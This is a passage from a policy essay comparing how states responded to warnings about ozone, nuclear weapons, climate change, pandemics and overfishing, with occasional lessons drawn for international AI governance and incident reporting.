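Historians and economists differ on why the ozone negotiations produced strong commitments. Edward Parson, whose history of the negotiations Sunstein quotes, gives most credit for the 50 percent cut to "an activist faction of U.S. officials" who took an extreme position and held it for months against opposition at home and abroad. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives more weight to science and stresses that states accepted real costs to avoid a danger nobody had yet proved. Barrett emphasises the treaty's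 design, especially the threat of trade restrictions and the payments to poorer countries.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they explain different things. Parson's explains why states agreed in 1987 to halve CFCs instead of freezing them. If the Americans had opened with a modest proposal, a compromise with Europe would probably have been close to a freeze. Benedick's explains why rich countries were willing to act before there was proof. Neither explains why almost every country later joined and then accepted a complete ban. Barrett's account of that is the most convincing.

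Barrett also concedes, in a footnote, that conditions were "unusually favourable" because ozone loss harmed every country and substitutes were fairly cheap. The low cost of substitutes may be the most important cause, because the others depended on it. American officials could more easily defend an extreme position once industry had stopped resisting, and rich countries could afford to pay poor ones because the total cost was small.

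Because substitutes were cheap, states might have given up CFCs without a treaty. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* tests this by estimating how CFC production rose with income per person between 1976 and 1988, before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and projecting that trend forward. It concludes, contrary to earlier research, that the protocol required more than states would have done anyway. But the trend cannot fully account for the better substitutes that came later, so the study may overstate the protocol's effect.

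### Why the warnings of 1945 did not lead to control of the bomb

The official American account of the atomic bomb, published days after the attack on Hiroshima, called it "a tool of unimaginable destructive power". The government's scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had already warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements could provide security after that. The lead ended as they had predicted, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

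In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, officials and scientists proposed that an international authority own dangerous nuclear materials and run the dangerous plants itself. They did not think inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because the first steps towards a reactor and a bomb are the same. OSTI, the US Energy Department's research archive, describes the plan as a worldwide monopoly over most of the major areas of atomic energy.

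Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, describes his main addition. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counter-proposal. The two plans reversed the order of the main steps:

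| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Set up the international authority | Ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months |
| **Second step** | Stop making bombs and destroy existing ones | Set up a system of control |
| **Veto over punishment** | None | Kept |

Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would have been exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still had bombs, or the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Neither government could learn enough from outside the other's borders to accept that risk.

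Giving up the bomb would also have been a major sacrifice. The United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers by April 1946 and relied on the bomb to make up for them, while the Soviet Union was working hard to build one. Wu criticises the Americans for trusting a technical plan too much and giving too little attention to what Moscow needed. A more tactful proposal might have kept the talks friendlier, but it is hard to see what the United States could have offered Stalin in place of a bomb. The UN Atomic Energy Commission reported a stalemate in May 1948.

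### Which nuclear tests could be detected from a distance

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. This gave the public a more immediate reason to want limits, and the superpowers began to discuss banning tests instead of weapons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the technical side of these talks.

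Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to work out which nuclear tests a country could detect. They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air, which produce sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and about tests at sea, which produce underwater sound waves. A deep underground test can be detected only because it shakes the ground, as earthquakes also do. The experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations, which they thought could identify 90 percent of underground events equivalent to at least 5 kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

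New American data soon undermined this agreement. In January 1959 the United States said the network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Another American scientist calculated that a country could muffle a test's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge cavity. Seismologists' readings of a 1961 test in New Mexico put the explosion about 130 kilometres underground, although it was at 350 metres. Under the Soviet Union's proposed criteria, it would have counted as an earthquake.

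Some of this pessimism was badly mistaken. By the early 1970s it was clear that the Soviet Union and China had almost no such confusing earthquakes. In 1960 the two sides had also come close to banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 20 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, this magnitude later turned out to correspond to only 2.5 kilotons, so the limit would have been about eight times as strict there as the experts thought.

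The West insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union because underground tests were hard to identify, but Moscow regarded inspections as a cover for spying. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three.

### What changed after the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, which was a telegraph line with a radio backup. Governments had discussed such a link before, but after the crisis both sides saw why they needed one. It was also cheap and required no trust, since each side could check whether the line worked.

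The US–Chinese channel for AI incidents likewise came soon after an emergency, the Hugging Face attack. Such an event can show governments that they have no quick way to talk to each other, and they can create one without giving up anything they value.

The Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, but it did not settle their dispute over inspections in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Richards and Zavales say that the crisis made both sides more willing to compromise, and the United States did lower its demand to between eight and ten inspections a year. Khrushchev would accept only two or three, and the talks on these terms broke down in January 1963.

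In July, Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. He also dropped his demand for a pause in underground testing while the two sides negotiated about it. The negotiators finished within ten days, using a text almost identical to a Western draft of August 1962, two months before the crisis. The crisis therefore did not produce the idea or the wording, though it may well have made Khrushchev more willing to accept them. His worsening quarrel with China may also have made an agreement with the West more attractive.

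The treaty has no provisions for inspection. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* says that "the inspection issue went away" once the negotiators left out underground tests. Each side relied on its own instruments, which were good enough to detect the kinds of test that the treaty banned.

### What the test ban left out

The treaty allowed the superpowers to keep developing nuclear weapons by testing them underground. American military leaders supported it only on condition that the country continued an extensive underground testing programme. In the three decades after the talks on a complete ban failed, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales see no sign that the treaty restrained the superpowers' weapons development. France and China, which did not sign, continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

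The treaty did much more to reduce fallout. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and campaign group, reports that levels began to approach the natural background after the treaty took effect. Richard Rhodes, a historian quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty also helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because testing underground is much more expensive for a country building its first bomb.

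Whether this was a strong commitment therefore depends on which warning one considers. States largely dealt with radioactive fallout, which had caused most of the public alarm about testing, but did very little about the far greater danger of nuclear war.

### Did alarm cause these commitments or only hasten them?

The timing suggests that alarm alone was not enough to produce strong commitments. Eleven years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Vienna Convention, which contained no cuts. States agreed to the first cuts after companies had made progress on substitutes. Underground testing was likewise a substitute for testing in the atmosphere. In April 1959 President Eisenhower offered to ban tests in the lower atmosphere and the oceans, and Khrushchev refused, complaining that the Americans would keep testing underground. The Soviet Union did not test underground until October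 1961. By 1963 both countries knew how to test underground and had just finished large series of atmospheric tests, so they gave up much less by accepting a partial ban than they would have in 1959.

But the warnings created the demand for these changes, and did not just speed up something that would have happened anyway. CFCs were cheap and useful, and without the theory of ozone loss nobody would have had much reason to replace them. Fear of fallout likewise gave governments a reason to move nuclear tests underground. In both cases, the change also became easier to make, which had a large influence on when states accepted it and how far they went.

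Verification also mattered, though more for weapons than for ozone. A country that secretly produced CFCs could make some money but not gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, so states could tolerate a system in which each government reported its own figures. Atmospheric measurements later provided some protection against false reports. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

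The later history of test bans shows that being able to check compliance is not enough to produce a strong commitment either. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the worldwide network proposed in Geneva. Better detection helped negotiators reach later treaties, but states did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not come into force. For most of that time, the nuclear powers wanted to continue testing.

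## When have severe warnings been followed by weak commitments?

Governments have responded weakly, at least at first, to severe warnings about climate change, pandemics and overfishing. The warnings eventually changed what many governments did, but usually years after experts had called for action. The record is longest for climate change and most exact for fisheries, because scientists recommend a catch in tonnes and governments then set a limit in the same unit.

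### What followed each climate report

The IPCC has published six full assessments since 1990 and a special report on 1.5 °C of warming in 2018. The table matches its findings with the agreements that followed.

| IPCC report | Main finding | Next agreement | What states accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Human emissions will warm the planet, but clear proof may be a decade or more away | Climate convention, 1992 | Richer countries aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000 |
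| 1995 | A "discernible human influence" on the climate | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Richer countries cut emissions by about 5% by 2008–12; binding |
| 2001 and 2007 | People are "likely", then "very likely", the main cause of recent warming | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | A 2 °C goal and voluntary pledges |
| 2013–14 | "Extremely likely" | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Every country submits a pledge of its own choosing |
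| 2018 | Staying at 1.5 °C requires very fast cuts | Katowice rules, 2018 | Common rules for reporting |
| 2021–23 | Human influence is "unequivocal" | Dubai decision, 2023 | A call to transition away from fossil fuels |

Experts became almost certain about climate change, but countries' legal duties did not become steadily stricter. In 1990 the IPCC calculated that keeping atmospheric carbon dioxide at that year's level would require an immediate cut of more than 60 percent in human emissions. Two years later, richer countries agreed only to aim not to increase their emissions over the decade. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits, but the United States never ratified it and developing countries had no limits. The Paris Agreement legally requires each country to submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but not to achieve what it pledged.

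Negotiators therefore gave up binding emissions limits in the Paris Agreement in return for much wider participation. Wider participation mattered because by 2013 the countries with binding Kyoto limits produced only a small share of the world's emissions. But most countries could join without changing their plans.

Emissions kept growing throughout. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the latest Emissions Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), reports that they grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. At those rates, the world now emits about 65 percent more than in 1990.

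### How far pledges fall short

Each year, UNEP compares countries' pledges with the emissions cuts that would meet the Paris temperature goals. In its 2026 report, published in October, UNEP concludes that the world can no longer limit the overshoot of 1.5 °C to a tenth of a degree. It now measures pledges against a "lowest overshoot" path, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100.

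| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries fulfil all their pledges | 5–8% cut | 11–15% cut |
| Needed to stay below 2 °C | 11% cut | 24% cut |
| Needed for the lowest overshoot of 1.5 °C | 18% cut | 45% cut |

The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Even if countries keep all their pledges, including those that depend on foreign aid, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes above the 2 °C path and 16 billion above the lowest-overshoot path, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

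A year earlier, UNEP had put the 2035 gap for 1.5 °C at 23 billion tonnes, the Mail & Guardian reported. The new figure is almost a third lower, but Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist at Imperial College London and a lead author for UNEP, warns that the drop is not progress. UNEP had to abandon its old 1.5 °C path, which assumed that deep cuts would begin in 2020, and replace it with one that is still possible but allows more warming. Measured against the old path, the gap would have grown to 25 billion tonnes. When a body measures governments against the best outcome still available, the gap it reports will shrink whenever delay puts better outcomes out of reach.

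The gap between pledges and actual policies has also narrowed, but largely because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations after the United States left the Paris Agreement. Without that change, there would have been little overall progress, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

Keeping a pledge doesn't prove much either. Rogelj observes that the countries on track to meet their pledges typically chose targets that allowed much higher emissions than they were already heading for.

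### How projected warming has changed

When states adopted the Paris Agreement, projections pointed to 3–3.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a Vietnamese journal's account of UNEP's 2025 report. The more recent projections are lower:

| UNEP report | Current policies continue | Countries fulfil their pledges |
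|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C |

Projected warming has fallen by between 0.2 and 0.9 °C since Paris, depending on which figures you compare. Some of the yearly changes come from changes in method. UNEP's new calculations accounted for a third of the 0.3 °C improvement in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, attributes the worse outlook in 2026 to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions (NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026)).

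It's hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the Paris Agreement. UNEP finds that solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and that climate policies have reduced emissions. But some of the most important policies, such as Germany's subsidies for solar power, began before the agreement. The warnings may have done more by persuading a few governments to pay for new technology than by producing treaties.

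### The argument over one verb

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, they asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5 °C of warming. *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* found that to limit warming to that level, carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Governments approved the report's summary in October 2018.

Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Because the conference decided by consensus, negotiators dropped the paragraph about the report. A week later they compromised by welcoming its "timely completion" without endorsing its findings.

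All four governments had taken part in approving the summary two months earlier, though the American government said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. The dispute did not directly affect emissions.

### How the Antalya conference failed

Less than three weeks after UNEP published its 2026 figures, governments met in Antalya, Turkey, for COP31, the 31st UN climate conference. The talks ran almost 50 hours over time and ended on 22 November without agreement on the two main political texts, known together as the Antalya Pact. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the last draft acknowledged the coming overshoot and the need to limit it, but did not mention fossil fuels. The draft also referred to carbon capture and storage, which critics feared would become an excuse to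 keep producing fossil fuels.

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft COP31 cover deal. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, called it "unconscionable" to leave fossil fuels out (allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*). António Guterres said there was "no ambiguity in the science". Reports of the dispute don't suggest that doubt about the danger caused it.

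Observers disagree about who was to blame. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament research service, 2026) says a small group of countries blocked any mention of fossil fuels, while a larger group would not accept a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance.

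These accounts are compatible, because each side could veto the other's text. The EU and its allies vetoed a text weaker than one states had already accepted, much as supporters of the cluster munitions ban had in 2011. They kept the 2023 Dubai wording as the most recent agreement on fossil fuels, but lost the pact's calls for action on methane, forests and electricity.

Governments did adopt separate decisions on matters such as adaptation and a fair transition for workers. They could not agree on an agenda item about how the climate talks make decisions, so the item passes to the next session. States have never adopted a general voting rule for these talks, because adopting one would require consensus. The European Parliament's researchers say the failure has increased calls for reform.

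### Whether the weak climate agreements were worth having

Climate warnings appear to have had a slow effect. Emissions growth has slowed and projected warming has fallen, but not fast enough to keep the 1.5 °C goal within reach without a substantial overshoot.

Some worry that severe warnings can also lead governments to do less. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticises a separate UNEP report, published in September, for describing the problem without properly analysing solutions such as phasing out fossil fuels. Returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 would also mean removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, about eight years of current emissions. A government that counts on future removal has an excuse to cut less today. The worry is plausible, but there is no good evidence yet that warnings about overshoot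 have had this effect.

The best argument for the 1992 convention is that a stronger agreement would not have included the countries that mattered. The convention made governments count their emissions and meet every year, and it led to both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Under Paris, nearly every country published a plan that voters, courts and investors could hold it to. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) lists changes since then that supporters can cite, including a boom in renewable energy and slower growth in coal and oil than forecasters expected.

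The argument against the climate convention's gradual approach is that it took 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement, under which almost every country made a pledge. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1 °C to peak warming. A weak first step is worthwhile if states can strengthen it before the damage becomes permanent, as they did with the ozone treaty within three years. If AI capabilities keep growing at close to their recent speed, a framework that matured as slowly as the climate convention would be of very little use.

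### What the pandemic panel asked for

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The first known cases of Covid-19 appeared about three months later, too soon for any government to have done much. But experts had given similar warnings after SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014, and most countries were still badly prepared.

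WHO members then asked for an independent review. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reported in May 2021. The panel recommended that states adopt a pandemic convention within six months. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part.

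The table compares some of the panel's main recommendations with what states did.

| Panel, 2021 | Result | Dropped or softened? |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO may publish news of an outbreak at once, without the government's approval | No such power in the agreement | Dropped |
| WHO investigators may visit any country at short notice | No such power in the agreement | Dropped |
| Heads of state sit on a Global Health Threats Council | States have not created one | Dropped |
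| A new facility raises $5–10 billion a year for preparedness, and $50–100 billion in a crisis | A mechanism to coordinate funding, plus a World Bank fund that opened in 2022 with under $2 billion | Softened |
| States arrange in advance for the transfer of vaccine technology | Transfer on "mutually agreed" terms | Softened |
| Members' fees cover two thirds of the WHO's core budget | Members agreed in 2022 to aim for half by 2030–31 | Softened |

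States dropped the powers that would have checked whether governments were telling the truth. The panel had concluded that the WHO could have declared an international emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did, and that rules requiring the WHO to defer to governments had slowed the response. To reassure governments about their sovereignty, states included an article in the Pandemic Agreement specifying that the agreement does not let the WHO order a country to close its borders, vaccinate its people or impose a lockdown.

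Like Moscow in the test ban talks, governments were much more willing to accept general duties than foreign inspectors. They may also fear what happens to a country that reports bad news. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and many countries responded by banning flights from the region. Punishing a country for raising an alarm gives the next government a reason to stay silent. Governments could likewise avoid reporting AI accidents through an incident channel if doing so led to sanctions or lost customers for their companies.

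### The missing annex on pathogens and vaccines

The most concrete part of the Pandemic Agreement is an exchange. Countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, during a pandemic, manufacturers that join the system would make 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices.

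States could not settle the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) in the Pandemic Agreement, so they left them to an annex. They meant to adopt the annex in May 2026 but missed that date, and a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) says governments now aim to finish by May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they have planned three more sessions for January, February and March. No country can ratify the agreement until the annex is ready (Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026)). The agreement therefore binds nobody yet, even though a serious Ebola epidemic in Congo has given the WHO's director-general a new reason to press for it.

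Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September negotiators were still discussing such basic questions as which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases may take part. Some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

Each side of this exchange has something the other wants, which should make a deal easier than one that burdens everyone. The difficulty is probably timing. A country has to hand over its samples within days, while the vaccines arrive months later, when richer countries also want them. Poorer countries therefore want firm guarantees before they share anything, and they have reason to be wary. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples around the start of 2007 because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines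 it could not expect to afford.

That dispute is also the best argument for the Pandemic Agreement. In 2011, after four years of talks, WHO members adopted a framework for pandemic influenza. Manufacturers that use the WHO's flu network promise the WHO a share of their future vaccines. The new agreement would extend a similar bargain to other diseases and roughly double the share. It would also create a regular conference where members could later add stronger duties. If states finish the annex, the agreement would be a real improvement on 2020, when poorer countries had no such claim on Covid vaccines.

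The warnings before Covid had almost no visible effect on what states agreed to. The pandemic itself did affect what they agreed to, but slowly, and much of the urgency had gone by the time governments were ready to adopt an agreement. Covid differs from AI, whose most serious harms lie in the future, but it suggests that even a disaster that killed millions does not by itself make states accept inspections.

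### How far EU ministers exceed scientific advice

Fisheries ministers from EU countries set annual catch limits for most commercial fish stocks. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, recommends how much boats can catch. It can recommend a precise figure partly because governments have already told it what they want to achieve, normally the largest catch that a stock can sustain over the long term. No assessment body for AI has a similar agreed objective.

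The European Commission estimated that limits exceeded the sustainable catch by between 45 and 59 percent in every year from 2003 to 2009. The excess fell to 34 percent in 2010, 23 percent in 2011 and 11 percent in 2012. Researchers led by the economist Griffin Carpenter found that ministers set about seven in ten limits above the advice between 2001 and 2015, by an average of around 20 percent.

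These averages depend heavily on how the analyst weights large and small stocks. Suppose scientists advise a catch of 1,000 tonnes of sole and 100,000 tonnes of herring, and ministers allow 2,000 and 105,000. The average excess for the two stocks is 52.5 percent, but the total catch is only about 6 percent above the advice. The first figure is more useful to someone worried about the sole. The excess can also fall because stocks recovered and scientists advised larger catches, even if ministers became no more cautious.

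Ministers can decide by qualified majority, so consensus rules cannot explain the excess. The limits are also binding, and the Commission can take governments to court. A more likely cause is the way ministers divide the catch. Each country has had a largely fixed share of each stock since 1983, which prevents an annual dispute over shares. But it also means that a minister can usually get more fish for the boats at home only by raising the total. A country with a 20 percent share needs the total to rise by five tonnes to gain one, and every other fishing country gains as well. Raising the total reduces future catches, and future fishermen have no part in the negotiations.

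In 2013 the EU adopted a law requiring sustainable fishing rates by 2015 where possible and by 2020 at the latest. Ministers then set catch limits closer to scientific advice but missed the deadline for some stocks. For eastern Baltic cod, the scientific body ICES advised no catch from 2020. Ministers had stopped boats from targeting the cod but still allowed 2,000 tonnes of accidental catch in 2020 and 595 tonnes in 2021, and the stock has not recovered. They did not ban accidental catch completely because that would also have closed profitable fisheries for other species.

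The effect of the advice was therefore slow, though fairly clear. The best defence of the early limits is that they created a system of quotas, landing records and shares that later ministers could tighten without starting again. Ministers would also have struggled to impose a deep cut on fishing towns in a single year. That is a reason to phase in the advice over a few years, but not to set limits above it for decades.

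### How the bluefin tuna limits tightened

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits for bluefin, a fish that can sell for more than a car in Japan. Its members normally decide by consensus, and a member can opt out of a decision by objecting in time. The table covers the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean stock.

| Year of the limit | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) | Excess over the highest advised figure |
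|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 15,000 | 29,500 | 97% |
| 2009 | 8,500–15,000 | 22,000 | 47% |
| 2010 | 8,500–15,000 | 13,500 | None |
| 2011 | Up to 13,500 | 12,900 | None |
| 2013 | About 12,900–13,500 | 13,400 | None |

Boats exceeded even the high limits. ICCAT's scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, twice the limit and four times the advised catch. An outside review panel reported in 2008 that the management of this fishery was widely regarded as "an international disgrace".

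ICCAT members cut the catch limit for Atlantic bluefin by almost 40 percent between 2009 and 2010, although the scientific advice was the same for both years. The main change was the threat of a trade ban from outside the commission. In 2009 Monaco proposed listing the species under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, which would have banned all international trade in it. That October, ICCAT's scientists found that the stock probably met the criteria for a ban. The commission cut the limit to 13,500 tonnes in November, four months before the CITES vote.

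CITES members rejected the trade ban in March 2010, by 68 votes to 20. ICCAT still lowered its catch limit a little further that November, even though the threat of a ban had passed. By then it could also enforce its rules better. Each fish needed documents showing who had caught it, observers travelled on the large net boats, and governments were scrapping part of their fleets. Japan bought most of the catch and could turn away fish without the right papers, so exporters could no longer profit much from cheating.

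The trade threat worked here much as it did in the ozone treaty, although it came from a different organisation, where countries without bluefin fleets also had a vote. ICCAT's members had to choose between a smaller fishery and possibly none. The warning took effect slowly, and its effect became much stronger when fishing countries risked losing their market by ignoring it.

The weak plan of 2006 has a reasonable defence too. Its catch limit was nearly double the advised level, but it also raised the minimum size of fish that boats could land and lengthened the closed season. Members added the catch documents soon afterwards. By the time they wanted a strict limit, they already had some of the measures needed to enforce it. The stock recovered well enough for ICCAT to allow 40,570 tonnes a year from 2023.

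ICCAT was also lucky, because an unusually large number of the bluefin hatched in 2003 had survived and were reaching breeding age as the limits tightened. Canada was less fortunate with its northern cod. In 1989 government scientists advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister, worried about jobs in Newfoundland, allowed 235,000. Foreign boats caught some of the same cod outside Canadian waters, but Canada managed most of the stock and could set a lower limit without any other state's consent. The cod collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992. It did not end the ban until 2024, when it allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes.

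## What do comparisons across many treaties show?

The ozone, climate, nuclear and fisheries cases differ in so many ways that they fit several explanations. Some researchers have therefore compared treaties systematically, in samples ranging from two cases to more than 200. Their work is much more informative about which problems states solve and which clauses attract members than about whether alarm helps.

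### Ozone and forests

Governments agreed on a strict treaty to protect the ozone layer, but on forests they could agree only on a non-binding statement in 1992. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov compared the two cases in *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation* (2003). According to his profile at the Clean Energy Research Group, he has 20 years of experience with UN conferences and took part in negotiating the Paris Agreement.

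Dimitrov argued that other scholars had treated scientific knowledge as a single thing. He separated it into knowledge of how large a problem is, what causes it, and what harm it does across borders.

| Kind of knowledge | Ozone in 1987 | Forests in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | Uncertain | Fairly good, from UN surveys |
| Causes | Still unproven | Fairly well understood |
| Harm across borders | Well understood: more ultraviolet light and skin cancer | Poorly understood; the clearest damage was local |
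| Result | Binding cuts | No treaty |

He argues that a government has to know what it loses from other countries' behaviour before it can judge what their restraint is worth. If a country clears a hillside and its own valley floods, its neighbours have little reason to pay it to keep the trees or to accept limits themselves.

The main weakness of this explanation is that it rests on two cases, which also differ in other ways that could explain the outcomes. CFCs had cheap substitutes and few producers, while forests cover land that governments regard as their own and that many people depend on for their livelihoods. Later events also count against a strong version of the argument. Scientists now know much more about how forest loss adds to global warming, but there is still no global forest treaty. In 2008, Lawrence Susskind noted in *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System*,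 published in Issues in Science and Technology, that states had been discussing one for decades.

A slightly larger comparison suggests that knowledge of shared harm helps but is not enough. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* (Andresen, Baral and colleagues, 2018) reviewed six environmental regimes, meaning the rules and procedures states set up to deal with a problem.

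| Problem | Where the alarm came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | American scientists | A rare success |
| Acid rain in Europe | Swedish and Norwegian scientists | Fairly good |
| Waste in the North Sea | Mostly the press | Fairly good |
| Climate | American scientists | Emissions kept rising |
| Biodiversity | Several scientific bodies, which agreed on the severity | Losses sped up |
| Whaling | Marine scientists, from about 1900 | Whaling nations ignored them for decades; a ban came in 1982 |

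On Dimitrov's argument alone, whaling and climate change should both have produced early action, because whales in the open sea and a warming atmosphere are plainly shared. Andresen and colleagues conclude that political conflict matters more than scientific certainty, because even a firm scientific consensus tends to achieve little where states' interests clash sharply. Their explanation may be partly circular, though, since researchers who know how a negotiation ended can easily call the failures "malign" problems and the successes "benign" ones.

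By Dimitrov's test, the AI assessments are strongest on the evidence that matters least for reaching an agreement. They contain a good deal about the extent of the problem, such as how quickly systems are improving and how many people use them, and something about its causes, such as why safeguards fail. Evidence of harm across borders is patchier. Cyber attacks cross borders, but biased decisions and lost jobs mostly cause harm within one country. A loss of control could affect every country, but the assessments give little detail about how a failure in one country's laboratory would reach another country's hospitals or banks. If Dimitrov is right, providing that detail would help an agreement more than another finding that the models have become more capable.

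### Whether treaties achieve what they are for

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of treaties' effects. Steven Hoffman, who led it, writes at Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations. The statistical analysis used the 82 higher-quality evaluations.

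The evaluations measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty), and pooled the z-statistics by policy area. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effect. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

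In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman examine four design features of treaties. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

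This goes further than the evidence allows, and the reason lies mostly in the pooling.

A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. Suppose that a trade treaty and a human rights treaty each improve their target by 10 percent. Trade records are plentiful, so the standard error might be 2 percentage points, which gives a z of 5. Records of torture are sparse, so the standard error might be 8 points, which gives a z of 1.25, too low to be statistically significant even though the treaties worked equally well. Unless the analyst corrects for the amount of data, part of the apparent advantage of trade treaties may come from better data on trade.

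The studies also define success differently. The journal *International Environmental Agreements* published a review of its first two decades, *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, which notes that some analysts ask whether a treaty solved the problem, while others look at its outputs or at broader ideas of success. A treaty that slowed a decline could therefore count as a success under some of these definitions but not others.

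Averages can also hide exceptions. If one environmental treaty worked very well and nine did nothing, the pooled result could easily be "no measurable effect", and a government couldn't learn from it how to imitate the successful treaty. Finding no effect also doesn't prove that treaties failed, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many may have been studied too little to show a benefit. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

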